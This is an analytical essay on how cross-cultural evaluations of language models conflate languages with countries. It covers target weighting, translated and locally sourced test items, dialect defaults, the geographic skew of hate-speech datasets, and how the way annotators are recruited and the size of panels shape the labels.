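The inequalities above apply to distances, and this study uses correlation, so they do not hold exactly here. Pooling usually has a similar effect, though. If several countries' answers are about equally spread out and a model's average correlation with them is positive, the model will correlate at least that strongly with the average of their answers.

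The study has other limits. It assigns Danish and Dutch to one country each, although Dutch is also an official language of Belgium and Suriname. For Portuguese, it considers only Brazil and Portugal. The researchers discarded answers in the wrong language or format, which left between 111 and 299 of the 300 answers for each combination of model and language. They conclude that even the national level may be too coarse, and that the link between language and culture is especially loose for English and Portuguese.

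### Countries that are easy to fit

A country can also score well simply because its people's answers are close to the average. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, asked ten models to answer a questionnaire about cultural values as an average person from each of 20 countries. The models gave much the same moderate answers for every country. India was the best-aligned country when judged by distance alone, mainly because Indians' answers lie near the average of all the countries.

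To correct for this, Sukiennik and colleagues divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country, so a higher ratio is better. The United States came first with 1.99, followed by Germany with 1.13, while India had 1.02 and Portugal 0.62. But a country whose answers matched the global average exactly would get a ratio of zero however well a model described it, unless the model's error were also zero.

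Comparing the model with the average of all countries is more informative. Liu, Kaneko and Chu do this in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, using World Values Survey data from 66 countries and territories. Their alignment score runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how much of the model's distribution of answers would have to move, and how far, to match the country's. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, scored 0.895 for Chile, one of its highest results, and 0.786 for Egypt. But the average of all countries fitted Chile better than the model did, so the high score reflects Chileans' closeness to the average more than the model's knowledge of Chile.

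Researchers could do the same within a language. The distance between the pooled Spanish target and Uruguay's answers is the error a model would make for Uruguay if it matched the Spanish target perfectly. Publishing this distance beside the model's actual error would help separate the effect of pooling from the model's mistakes.

Liu, Kaneko and Chu propose the average human distribution as the ideal goal, since no model can match every country at once. That premise is correct for any single answer, by the triangle inequality. But the conclusion does not follow, because there are many possible averages and each gives influence to different people.

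### Whose norms each choice of weights counts

Weighting countries by their number of speakers counts every speaker equally. It is a natural choice for a developer who wants to know how well a model serves a typical user, but it gives countries with few speakers almost no influence. Researchers must also decide who counts as a speaker. Jin and colleagues count only first-language speakers in their mapping. A Portuguese target built with that rule would exclude the many Angolans and Mozambicans who learned Portuguese at school, even if they use it every day.

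Equal weights count every country the same, as votes in the United Nations General Assembly do. In a Spanish target, each Uruguayan would then count nearly forty times as much as each Mexican. This prevents large countries from dominating the target because of their population, but a majority of similar countries can still outweigh an unusual one. If agreement on a question were 40% in 17 Spanish-speaking countries and 80% in the eighteenth, the target with equal weights would be about 42%, almost the same as in the earlier example with weights of 95% and 5%.

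A researcher who merges the survey files without setting weights still weights each country by its number of respondents. The latest wave of the World Values Survey had 1,200 respondents in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States, so a country's influence would depend on how many interviews its survey team conducted. In the Moral Machine, it would depend on how many people happened to visit the website, and neither basis for weighting is easy to justify.

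Other researchers use one country to represent a language. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that they treat a language as a proxy for its dominant culture. Their study uses Egypt for Arabic and the United States for English. They note that people give more attention to French from France than to French from Senegal, and they suggest prompts in dialect as a partial remedy.

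Sukiennik and colleagues aimed to choose languages relatively exclusive to one country, but their list pairs Spanish with Spain and Portuguese with Portugal, even though most speakers of each language live in Latin America.

The advantage of using one country is that the target describes an actual population. A pooled target may match nobody, like the 60% in the example. Using one country is misleading only if the results are mislabeled. AlKhamissi and colleagues' Egyptian results are good evidence about Egypt but would be poor evidence about "Arabic". The survey data allow finer comparisons, and *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) uses them to treat Egypt, Jordan and Morocco separately.

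The last option is to report the error for the worst-served country. This assumes that a model should not be badly wrong about any national community, however small. In the example with 18 countries, the best answer by this standard is 60%, which is 20 points off for every country. A single unusual country would therefore pull the answer far from the other 17, and if its survey sample were small, its difference might be due to chance. It could also pull the answer toward harmful norms, and Jin and colleagues warn that closer agreement with a population is not always desirable.

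The worst-served country is worth reporting alongside the average. Dao-Sy and colleagues reduced the average distance of the model Phi-4 from human preferences by 24%, but the distance fell in only 18 of the 20 countries, which the average alone would not have shown.

Weighting each country by its number of speakers seems the most defensible way to produce a single summary figure, provided that the error for each country appears next to it. Readers who prefer other weights can then calculate their own average, which they could not do from the pooled score alone because many combinations of country errors produce the same score.

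## Where the test items come from

Even when researchers weight people's answers carefully, a score still depends on the test items. Test-makers usually get items for a new language by translating English ones or by collecting text that speakers of the language have written. Both methods tie the items to a particular country, often without anyone having chosen it.

### One question in two kinds of Portuguese

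Suppose that an American test contains this invented item: "Your friend, who is 30, has had one beer. He offers you a ride so that you don't have to take the bus. Is it all right for him to drive?" The answer key says yes, because one beer normally leaves an adult below the American legal limit. The wording and the legal position differ between Brazil and Portugal:

| English original | For Brazil | For Portugal |
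|---|---|---|
| your friend | *seu amigo* | *o teu amigo* |
| a ride | *uma carona* | *uma boleia* |
| take the bus | *pegar o ônibus* | *apanhar o autocarro* |
| drive | *dirigir* | *conduzir* |
| Legal after one beer? Normally yes | No | Normally yes |

A translation system with a single setting for Portuguese will probably produce Brazilian wording. The answer key stays the same as in English, although Brazil penalises drivers for any measurable amount of alcohol. The translated item therefore has Brazilian wording but an American answer, which is wrong in Brazil and correct in Portugal.

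Checking the translation may not reveal the problem. A reviewer from Lisbon would replace *ônibus* with *autocarro* and see nothing wrong with the answer. A reviewer from São Paulo would accept the wording and might object to the answer, but only if the review form asked about it.

### Which variety a translator produces

According to *Tradutor* (2025), Google Translate long did not distinguish between varieties of Portuguese and only recently added a separate model for European Portuguese. Some other translation systems still list "Portuguese" without naming a variety.

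Many test-makers now translate with general-purpose language models, which also tend to default to one variety of a language. For *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026), two linguists wrote 74 Portuguese conversations that avoid anything specific to Brazil or Portugal. A judge model then scored the tested models' replies from 0 (Brazilian) to 100 (European). When the prompt named no variety, Llama 3.3 70B scored 15. Some newer models were more balanced, with Gemma 4 31B scoring 49 and Gemini 3 Flash 64. A score near 50 can also come from replies that mix the two varieties, which the linguists often saw in weaker models. When the prompt asked for European Portuguese, Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.8 and Llama 3.3 only 68. Gemini 3 Flash was also the judge, but its scores agreed with the linguists' at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other.

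*Teaching a Multilingual Translation Model Regional Varieties* (de la Torre Veguillas, Gerdt and colleagues, 2026) examined an open translation model that has one setting for all of Spanish. On sentences designed to bring out regional differences, the model used Spain's everyday vocabulary 62% of the time, but Spain's informal plural "you", *vosotros*, only 10%. The paper describes the output as a mixture that leans towards Latin America. Its example is a sentence about leaving a *celular* (the Latin American word for a mobile phone) in the *coche* (Spain's word for a car). But many Mexicans also say *coche*, so the sentence would pass as ordinary Mexican Spanish.

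The default matters less for formal text. In FLORES-200, a widely used set of formal sentences for testing translation, only about 1% of the Spanish reference translations contain vocabulary specific to Spain or Latin America. The default matters more for questions about everyday conduct, because they mention phones, buses and friends, and the words for these vary by region.

In Arabic, the usual default is Modern Standard Arabic. Jon, Bondok and Bojar (2026), in *Current state of LLMs for Arabic dialectal machine translation*, asked models to translate English sentences either "into Arabic" or into the Arabic of a named country. They compared the results with human translations, using a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping sequences of letters. These are the scores for GPT-4.1 mini:

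| Human translation | Prompt asks for "Arabic" | Prompt names the variety |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Standard Arabic | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| Egyptian | 32.5 | 52.2 |
| Syrian | 34.3 | 51.1 |
| Moroccan | 27.7 | 41.2 |
| Omani | 50.7 | 46.9 |

Naming the country helped everywhere except Oman, presumably because the Omani translations are close to the standard language. Some models used Modern Standard Arabic even when instructed not to. In a small manual evaluation, EuroLLM-9B's translations into Egyptian Arabic scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy but only 36 for being Egyptian. The test sentences may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate the scores. In *Does Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) Dominate Arabic Dialects in LLMs?*, Sallouh, Popovič and Färber (2026) looked inside five models for a cause of the tendency to use the standard language and found no sign that the models process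 dialects by way of it. They suggest that the standard's larger share of the training data and its more consistent spelling could explain the tendency.

Chinese test items carry an additional risk because software can convert the simplified characters of mainland China into the traditional ones of Taiwan without changing the words. A computer mouse is *shubiao* on the mainland and *huashu* in Taiwan, so a converted item can look Taiwanese but still use the mainland term. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models the definitions of 110 things that have different names in the two places. Every model used mainland terms in response to traditional-character prompts more often than it used Taiwanese terms in response to simplified-character ones.

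### The setting stays behind

Choosing the right variety would correct the words in the beer example but not the answer. MMLU, a large set of English exam questions that developers have translated into dozens of languages, has the same problem. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 28% of MMLU questions required culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, 84.9% were about North America or Europe. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026) criticises an Icelandic test made from American grade-school science questions, and argues that giving those questions to Icelandic pupils without adapting them would be just as questionable.

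Translators are usually right to leave a text's setting unchanged. In an example from *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026), an automatic evaluator first marked a translation down for keeping the *jin*, a Chinese unit of weight, instead of converting it to kilograms. It raised the score from 2 to 6 after seeing a reference translation that also kept the *jin*. Keeping such details is sensible in a novel, but it means that an American moral dilemma keeps its American setting in every language it is translated into.

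Quality checks often test for the same fidelity to the English. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), native speakers rated 50 translated prompts per language for naturalness and for how well they preserved the English meaning. Reviewers for *The Alignment Veto* (2025) also judged whether people would respond to a translated survey question as they would to the English one. This standard suits surveys, where differences in the answers should come from the respondents and not from the wording. But the reviewers signed up by language rather than by country, and a phrase that works in Cairo may not work in Casablanca.

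Test-makers can instead rewrite items for their new setting. Vintar and colleagues describe a Slovenian test of implied meaning whose developers replaced the cultural references in the English original and sometimes rewrote whole examples. Such changes make scores harder to compare, because a difference between the English and Slovenian scores may come from the items. Test-makers who rewrite items also have to decide which country to adapt them to, a decision they can avoid when translating. The choice is obvious for Slovenian but not for Spanish, which is spoken in many countries.

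### Where hate-speech data come from

Collecting text that people wrote in the language avoids the American setting, but that text still comes from particular places. The most thorough evidence concerns hate speech, where developers use labelled posts to train and test models that recognise abuse. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found 143 candidate datasets and kept the 75 that were documented, obtainable and about hate speech. They cover Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. English accounted for all such datasets in 2016 but only 39% by 2023.

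The researchers then examined which countries the English, Arabic and Spanish data came from, most of which was from Twitter. They obtained tweet IDs from 19 datasets and looked up where the users were. If a tweet had coordinates, they used those. Otherwise they used Google's geocoding service to convert the location in the user's profile, such as "Manchester", into a country. In a manual check, 92 to 96% of these conversions were correct.

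| Language | Tweets located | Share of all posts in the datasets | Main countries of authors | Examples of under-represented countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50,116 | 8% | United States, United Kingdom | India, Nigeria, Pakistan |
| Arabic | 247,408 | 52% | Jordan | Egypt, Algeria, Iraq |
| Spanish | 13,273 | 27% | Chile, Spain | Colombia, Venezuela, Peru |

Tonneau and colleagues checked whether countries were over-represented by comparing the authors with everyone who tweeted in the language on one day in September 2022, with Facebook and Instagram users, and with all speakers of the language. The main countries in the table had a far larger share of the authors than of either social media users or speakers. Richer countries were generally over-represented and poorer ones under-represented.

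The distortion is easiest to see for Arabic. One dataset of 403,688 tweets, collected from users in Jordan's main cities, makes up 84% of the Arabic posts in the survey. Jordanians are only about 3% of Arabic speakers, so they are over-represented more than twentyfold. If a model were tested on all these posts together, its "Arabic" score would mostly measure how well it recognised hate speech in Jordan.

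The causes of the imbalance between countries differ by language. The country shares in the English datasets closely follow those of English-language Twitter, with a correlation of 0.99, so the platform accounts for much of the imbalance. The correlation is only 0.43 for Spanish and 0.21 for Arabic, where researchers' choices matter more. Most of these choices were deliberate. For example, the Jordanian team wanted Jordanian tweets, and a Chilean team searched for posts with Chilean keywords. Creators of English datasets almost never mentioned a country.

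The English result is the least certain because it is based on 8% of the posts. Most of the others were missing because they came from platforms other than Twitter, or because the researchers could not obtain the tweet IDs or retrieve the metadata. People who state their location may also differ from those who do not. But the missing posts would have to come from very different places than the 8% to give India or Nigeria their proper share.

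A newer count of Spanish web pages also suggests Spain is over-represented. De la Torre Veguillas and colleagues sorted 250.9 million documents from a corpus used to train translation models, using web addresses and a program that recognises regional wording. About 71 million passed a strict filter for Spain and 62 million a similar filter for Latin America, although Spain has less than a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers. Nearly half passed neither filter. The Latin American filter removed texts that use *vos* for "you", as Argentines do, so it undercounts the region somewhat. The translation model trained on this corpus still tends to produce Latin American Spanish, so a model's default variety is poor evidence of where its training text came from.

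### When the same word is a slur in one country

Whether a post is hateful can depend on the country it comes from. Tonneau and colleagues give the example of "Paki", which is a neutral abbreviation of "Pakistani" in Pakistan and a racial slur in the United Kingdom. The Spanish verb *fregar*, "to scrub", can have a misogynistic undertone in Spain that it lacks in Ecuador.

An English test might contain 100 posts with the word "Paki", used as an insult in 90 posts from Britain and as an abbreviation in 10 from Pakistan. A model that flags all 100 as hateful would be right 90% of the time but wrong about every post from Pakistan. If the labelers are all British, they may mark the Pakistani posts as hateful too. The model would then score 100%, and the results would no longer show its mistakes.

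A dataset labelled only by language cannot reveal either problem, because it does not record which posts came from Pakistan. Recording each post's country would be enough to reveal the first, but detecting the second would also require annotators who know how Pakistanis use the word.

A model's failure to detect hate speech can go unnoticed when the test items come from countries where that kind of hate is rare. The Fulani, a West African people, are frequent targets of online hate in Nigeria but not in Britain or the United States. A test built from British and American posts will contain few or no attacks on them, so missing such attacks will have little or no effect on a model's score.

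### What "local" means for a shared language

Some developers commission new questions in each language to avoid both translated settings and accidental samples. Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), at Meta, did this for *MultiLoKo*, a test of local knowledge with 500 questions in each of 31 languages. They sampled paragraphs from the 6,000 most visited Wikipedia pages in each language from 2016 to 2021. Annotators rated how local each topic was, from 1 (such as a small town's radio station) to 5 (such as a global celebrity), and the researchers discarded topics rated above 3. Native speakers then wrote questions about the remaining paragraphs, and other people reviewed and answered them. Translators also put the English questions into the other 30 languages so that the researchers could compare translated questions with locally written ones.

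A model's score in a language could differ by more than 20 points between local and translated questions. But the ranking of the 11 models by average score stayed the same, so translated items may be adequate for choosing a model even if they don't accurately measure how well it serves speakers of a particular language. A larger analysis summarised in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) found that scores on locally made tests agree better with people's preferences between models, but it did not control for some models being stronger at everything.

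For Icelandic or Japanese, "local" has a fairly clear meaning. For Spanish, it means any topic that interested enough readers of Spanish Wikipedia, wherever they lived. Under the rating scale, a politician known only within one country counts as local, which makes the ambiguity worse. A question about a Chilean senator and one about a Spanish television presenter would both qualify, although few people in either country could answer the other country's question. Hupkes and Bogoychev acknowledge that they did not control for country in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and French, or to a lesser extent in German and Dutch, and that the questions in these languages probably mix several places.

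Later work has kept the same unit. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,064 questions collected from native-language sources for 11 "language groups", including 186 on social norms and customs. Spanish and Portuguese are each a single group, so Brazil and Portugal share one score. The official source listed for French is Légifrance, the French government's legal database, which is of little use for questions about Senegal or Quebec. Malaysia and Indonesia receive separate scores because Malay and Indonesian are separate groups, although many linguists regard them as two standard forms of one language.

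The existing *MultiLoKo* questions would be fairly easy to divide by country, because each comes with the paragraph it is based on. Someone could label the Spanish-language questions as Mexican, Chilean or Spanish and report the results separately. But 500 questions spread over some twenty countries would leave many countries with only a handful, so reliable scores for places like Uruguay would require new questions.

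## Who is recruited to judge for a language

When annotators' judgments count as the correct answers, a few people in one country can become the reference population for a whole language. For example, three people in Lisbon might decide the correct answer to a Portuguese test item with Brazilian wording and a Brazilian setting.

### How researchers find annotators

Most researchers recruit through crowdsourcing platforms, websites where people do small tasks for money. No platform has enough members everywhere. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023) needed annotators in five English-speaking countries for *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* and had to use three platforms: Prolific for Australia, the United Kingdom and South Africa, Amazon Mechanical Turk for the United States, and Tictag for Singapore. Researchers who do not choose which countries to recruit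 from may get an unexpected mix. Tonneau and colleagues note that 48% of the crowdworkers who labelled one well-known set of English tweets came from Venezuela.

Researchers then filter the platform's members, often by asking for native speakers. When a language has several national standards, this filter doesn't determine which country the annotators come from. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia describes wars, required its Japanese annotators to live in Japan and its Chinese annotators to live in China, but accepted native English speakers from anywhere. It recruited three people per language, so the English panel could have been three Americans, or one Irish person and two New Zealanders. Asking for native speakers also excludes many Nigerians and Indians who use English every day but grew up with another language. Asking for fluency instead includes them,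 but favours people with more schooling.

Hardly anyone grows up speaking standard Arabic, so a "native speaker" of Arabic is a native speaker of some regional variety. The seven native Arabic speakers who labelled jokes for *Harm or Humor* (2026) spoke mostly Egyptian Arabic, and two of them lived in English-speaking countries. In *LLM Alignment for the Arabs*, Keleg (2025) criticises the common practice of assigning Arabic posts to annotators at random, regardless of dialect. He cites research in which annotators judged hate speech more harshly, and recognised sarcasm less often, when a post was in a dialect they did not speak. In 15 Arabic datasets, annotators also agreed less the further a text was from standard Arabic. Keleg thinks they may not have fully understood the words, and that cultural differences are another plausible cause.

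Filtering by residence selects different people from filtering by nationality. Lee and colleagues required annotators to be nationals and residents of the country and to have spent most of their lives there. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) set quotas by residence. Its "Arab Culture" region consists of Egypt, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar and the Emirates are foreigners, many of them from South Asia. Participants also had to report a high level of English. Some of the people who represent Arab norms in this dataset may therefore be Indian or Pakistani.

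Pay also affects who takes part. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) recruited 3,603 people and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, asked for unpaid help and received 15 submissions for 11 languages. Researchers with small budgets often turn to students, who made up most of the annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in six languages.

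Readers can allow for such choices only if the researchers report them. *ToxiREX* lists each annotator's age, gender, country, native language, politics, religion and sexuality. Such detail is unusual, at least for English. Tonneau and colleagues found that about two thirds of the Spanish and Arabic hate-speech datasets they surveyed give the origin of both posts and annotators, and that these origins at least partly match. None of the English datasets gives both. Most name only the crowdsourcing platform, so readers can't tell much about where the annotators are from when its workers live in many countries.

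### What a majority vote does to the smaller country

Researchers usually ask several annotators about each text and keep the majority's answer. Suppose that 70% of people in country A and 30% in country B find a certain text offensive (the figures are invented). If the researchers pick five people at random from one country, the chance that at least three of them call the text offensive is

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

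where p is the share of that country's people who find it offensive. For A this gives about 84%, and for B about 16%. The two countries differ by 40 percentage points in opinion but by 67 points in how often their panels produce the label "offensive".

Now suppose the researchers recruit by language alone, from a platform where 80% of the speakers live in A. The share of the pool that finds the text offensive is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%, and a panel of five calls it offensive about 72% of the time. Most people in B disagree with that label, but they could rarely have changed it, because 94% of such panels have a majority from A.

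Adding annotators from the same pool would make things worse for B, because a larger panel more reliably reproduces the pool's majority view, which is A's. With 25 people per text, the label would be "offensive" about 89% of the time, and with 101 people, more than 99%.

Small panels are also unreliable within a country. Two separate panels of five people from country A would give this text the same label only about 73% of the time. Two countries' labels will therefore sometimes differ even if their people think exactly alike, and a comparison of countries has to allow for this.

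### Five countries judge the same English posts

CREHate, Lee and colleagues' dataset, is the most direct test of whether annotators from different countries label the same English text differently. Of its 1,580 posts, 980 come from an older, mostly North American collection. The other 600 come from Reddit and YouTube comments in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore and South Africa, with 150 from each country. To find these newer posts, the researchers asked people in each country which groups are often targets of hate there and what words people use to express that hate.

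The 1,061 annotators came from these four countries and the United States. Each read a definition of hate speech and labelled posts in batches of 15 as "hate", "non-hate" or "I don't know". Batches contained hidden attention checks, and no annotator could supply more than 5% of the labels. Every post received five usable judgments from each country, and the majority judgment became that country's label.

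All five countries' labels agreed on only 56.2% of posts, and four of the five agreed on another 25.5%. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% of posts on average, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the United Kingdom. Agreement was higher on the North American posts (80.5%) than on those from the other four countries (76.2%), so a dataset of mostly American posts overstates agreement across the English-speaking world.

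The panels sometimes disagreed in unexpected ways. The British and Australian panels judged a post that called Malays' attitude "holier than thou" to be hateful, but the Singaporean panel did not, although Malays are a minority in Singapore. The British panel judged a comment with a British slur for Travellers to be hateful, while the Australian panel found it acceptable, perhaps because few Australians know the word. Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 posts on which countries differed. They attributed 44% of the disagreements to ambiguity, above all sarcasm, and 38% to subjective reactions, such as opinions on divisive topics.

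### Country or chance?

Lee and colleagues tested whether nationality mattered beyond ordinary differences between individuals by comparing the countries with random groups. For every post, they drew two groups of five from the 25 judgments, regardless of country, and took each group's majority label. They then calculated the share of posts on which the two labels matched, and repeated the procedure 100,000 times. The random groups agreed on 81% of posts on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points.

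| Groups compared | Distance from the random average, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Australia and United Kingdom | 3.2 above |
| United States and United Kingdom | 1.8 above |
| Average of all ten country pairs | 2.6 below |
| United Kingdom and Singapore | 5.0 below |
| South Africa and Singapore | 8.4 below |

These distances make it very unlikely that the pattern is due to chance, but the effect is small on average. Pairs of countries disagreed on an average of 21% of posts and random groups on 19%, so most of the disagreement between a typical pair of countries would have appeared between any two small panels. Singapore and South Africa disagreed about seven percentage points more than random groups did. Australians and Britons agreed more than random groups did, which supports treating them as one reference population for this task, but not adding Singapore to it.

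The random groups are an imperfect baseline because they mix countries. Comparing two panels from the same country would show more clearly how much disagreement comes from individuals, but this would need at least ten judgments per country for every post, and CREHate has five.

The panels also differed in age and recruitment platform. Among the South African annotators, 73% were in their twenties, compared with 60% of the Singaporeans and 3% of the Americans. All the Singaporeans came from one platform and all the Americans from another. If young people or Tictag's members judge hate speech unusually, that would appear in the results as a difference between countries. Platform cannot explain everything, since South Africans and Australians came from the same platform and Britons agreed closely with Americans from a different one. But Singapore's distance from the rest is the most striking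 result in the study and also the hardest to separate from the method of recruitment.

CREHate required annotators to consider how people of their nationality would see each post. Its labels therefore partly measure what annotators believe their compatriots think, which may exaggerate national differences if annotators rely on stereotypes.

### The same model, marked by five countries

Lee and colleagues also asked five language models whether each post was hateful, without naming a country, and compared the answers with each country's labels. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched.

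| Model | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | South Africa | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 70.6 | 72.5 | 72.4 | 69.3 | 71.9 |
| Orca 2 | 69.1 | 70.0 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 67.5 | 68.6 | 68.3 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| OPT | 69.3 | 66.3 | 64.7 | 66.9 | 64.1 |

Developers have since replaced all these models, but the comparison shows how much a score can depend on the choice of annotators. GPT-4's accuracy varied by six points across the columns even though its answers were the same in each. It matched the American labels about as often as two random groups of people matched each other, so it had little room to improve on American norms. Only the two GPT models had a statistically significant gap between their best and worst countries, and for GPT-3.5 the worst was South Africa, not Singapore.

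GPT-4 still scored lower on Singaporean labels than on American ones when the researchers kept only the posts on which all five of a country's annotators agreed. It matched 95% of the American labels and 87% of the Singaporean ones, so noisier labels were not the main cause of the gap, although Singaporean annotators agreed with each other less than Americans did. When the prompt asked whether a post was hateful in Singapore, GPT-4's accuracy on Singapore's labels fell slightly, to 73.3%.

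### More countries, fewer judgments per text

*D3CODE* covers more of the world than CREHate but in less detail. Davani and colleagues asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate how offensive English social media comments were on a five-point scale. They grouped the countries into eight regions and recruited at least 500 people in each region and at least 100 in each country except Qatar and South Korea. They limited the share of people under 30 because older people are rare on recruitment platforms. Each participant rated 40 of the 4,554 comments, half of which the researchers had chosen because earlier annotators disagreed about them.

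The researchers compared how much people agreed with others in their region and with people elsewhere. A ratio of 1 means that sharing a region makes no difference. The ratio was 1.36 for sub-Saharan Africa (Ghana and Nigeria), 1.31 for North America and 1.15 for Latin America. It was 1.00 for the "Sinosphere", which combines China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam, so the people grouped under that label did not share distinct norms about these comments. Agreement was low even within regions, at 0.09 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Individuals evidently differed a great deal, though the choice of contentious comments must have lowered the figures.

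Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention religious groups, gay people or transgender people. This fits the survey evidence that religion and sexuality divide countries more than most subjects do.

Participants could also say that they did not understand a comment. People in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said this about roughly 6% of comments, and people in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere about roughly 2%. It seems unlikely that Canadian participants understood English less well than Vietnamese participants. Perhaps people who are less sure of their English prefer to guess, in which case some ratings from sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere would be guesses about meaning rather than judgments of offence.

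Each comment in *D3CODE* has at least three ratings per region, but the three Latin American ratings might all come from Brazil. *D3CODE* can therefore show overall differences between regions and broad differences between countries, but it cannot supply a Mexican or an Argentine label for a particular comment.

*EPIC*, an English corpus on irony, has a similar limitation. Frenda and colleagues (2023) collected short online exchanges from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, and recruited annotators from the same five countries. *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025), which reuses the corpus, reports 3,000 exchanges and 74 annotators, or about 15 per nationality. The median exchange has five judgments, or one per country if they are evenly spread. A majority vote on an exchange from India would then usually include four people who have never lived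 there.

Annotators may agree more when posts come from one country. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), annotators sorted tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. Their agreement, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.42 for a general English sample and averaged 0.57 for samples from individual English-speaking countries. The samples contained different tweets, so some may have been easier to judge.

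### Who is missing from well-known pools

PRISM, a dataset from 2024, records 1,500 people's conversations with language models and which answers they preferred. Its creators set out to include people from many cultures, and Zhang and colleagues call it the most diverse dataset of its kind before their own. Keleg found 51 participants from the Middle East, of whom 47 lived in Israel, two in Turkey and one each in Sudan and Kuwait. Only 14 participants anywhere described themselves as Middle Eastern or Arab, although more than 420 million people speak Arabic natively. Only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are in a language other than English. PRISM is therefore not a sound basis for any conclusion about what Arabs want from a chatbot.

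Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tried to improve on this with Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons, 66% of which are not in English. They recruited annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced a subset of 2,215 by age, gender and ethnicity within each country. But the French judgments come from France and the Portuguese ones from Brazil, with nobody from Senegal, Quebec, Portugal or Angola. For India the dataset offers only Hindi and English, so a Tamil speaker who knows neither could not take part. The paper states all this, and the data are good evidence about the five countries. However, a developer who uses the French part may describe the resulting model as aligned with "French speakers" in general.

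Even when annotators come from several countries, an answer can reflect the habits of just one. Speakers of different kinds of Arabic edited CIDAR, a collection of Arabic instructions and answers. In one of Keleg's examples, the correct thing for a man to wear to a family gathering is a *jellabiya* and *ghutra*, a robe and headscarf. In another, the correct way to eat the rice dish *kabsa* is by hand. Both answers suit parts of the Gulf but would puzzle many people in Tunis or Beirut. The native speakers who wrote them were probably right about their own surroundings.

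Safety research often relies on much smaller panels. To check an AI judge's ratings, *Who Pays More for Safety?* used one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese. Each compared about 100 pairs of answers, and their agreement with the judge was substantial, at 0.63 to 0.66 on a chance-corrected scale. This shows that the judge agreed with those three people, but not whether it would agree with other speakers of their languages, such as English speakers in Lagos. *How I Aligned Your Model* had one or two submissions per language. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which organises its items by country, had two native speakers per country check every item. It discarded any item that failed a basic check by either speaker, so one person could remove a question on a country's behalf.

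Governments have begun to take part in such tests. *Pluralis v0.1* (Parrish, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety test for Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Its contributors include staff of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Korea's AI Safety Institute. The test pairs innocent questions with pictures, such as "Should I gift this?" with a photo of a clock, an unlucky present in Chinese culture. Three local annotators judge each answer for safety and, separately, for cultural appropriateness.

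Tamil has a panel in each of two countries. Four people in Tamil Nadu, all Hindu and with a median age of 36, judged for India, while six people with a median age of 28 judged for Singapore. A region-aware evaluation should use separate panels when countries share a language, but these are tiny. The Indian panel included none of Tamil Nadu's millions of Muslims and Christians. The records are also uneven, since the company that recruited in Singapore did not ask about religion and much of the other information comes from a voluntary survey that 34 of 107 contributors answered. Nine of the researchers' partners and co-authors, eight of them graduate students, annotated the Korean prompts.

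Annotators in Singapore and Bangladesh agreed almost perfectly, at 0.91 or higher, while those in India, Pakistan and Taiwan reached 0.35 to 0.65. A few people of similar age and background may agree with each other but not with most of their country, so high agreement doesn't show that a panel is representative. Moderate agreement among people of different religions could reflect a country's views more accurately. *GENDIS* (2026), which had three annotators each in India, Kenya and Nigeria label comments about gender, acknowledges that panels of this size cannot fully represent a country.

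### How many annotators a country needs

The number of annotators needed depends on what the researchers want to know. If they want to know whether two countries differ about one particular text, a standard formula gives the approximate number of people required in each:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each country who find the text offensive. The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and the conventional 80% chance of detecting a real one.

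| Share in country A | Share in country B | Annotators needed per country |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 21 |
| 60% | 40% | 95 |
| 55% | 45% | 389 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of annotators needed. CREHate's five annotators per country are too few even for the first row, so its label for any single post is unreliable, though its totals over 1,580 posts are reliable. If 60% of a country's people find a text offensive, the majority of a five-person panel will agree with them only 68% of the time. Raising that to 90% takes about 41 people.

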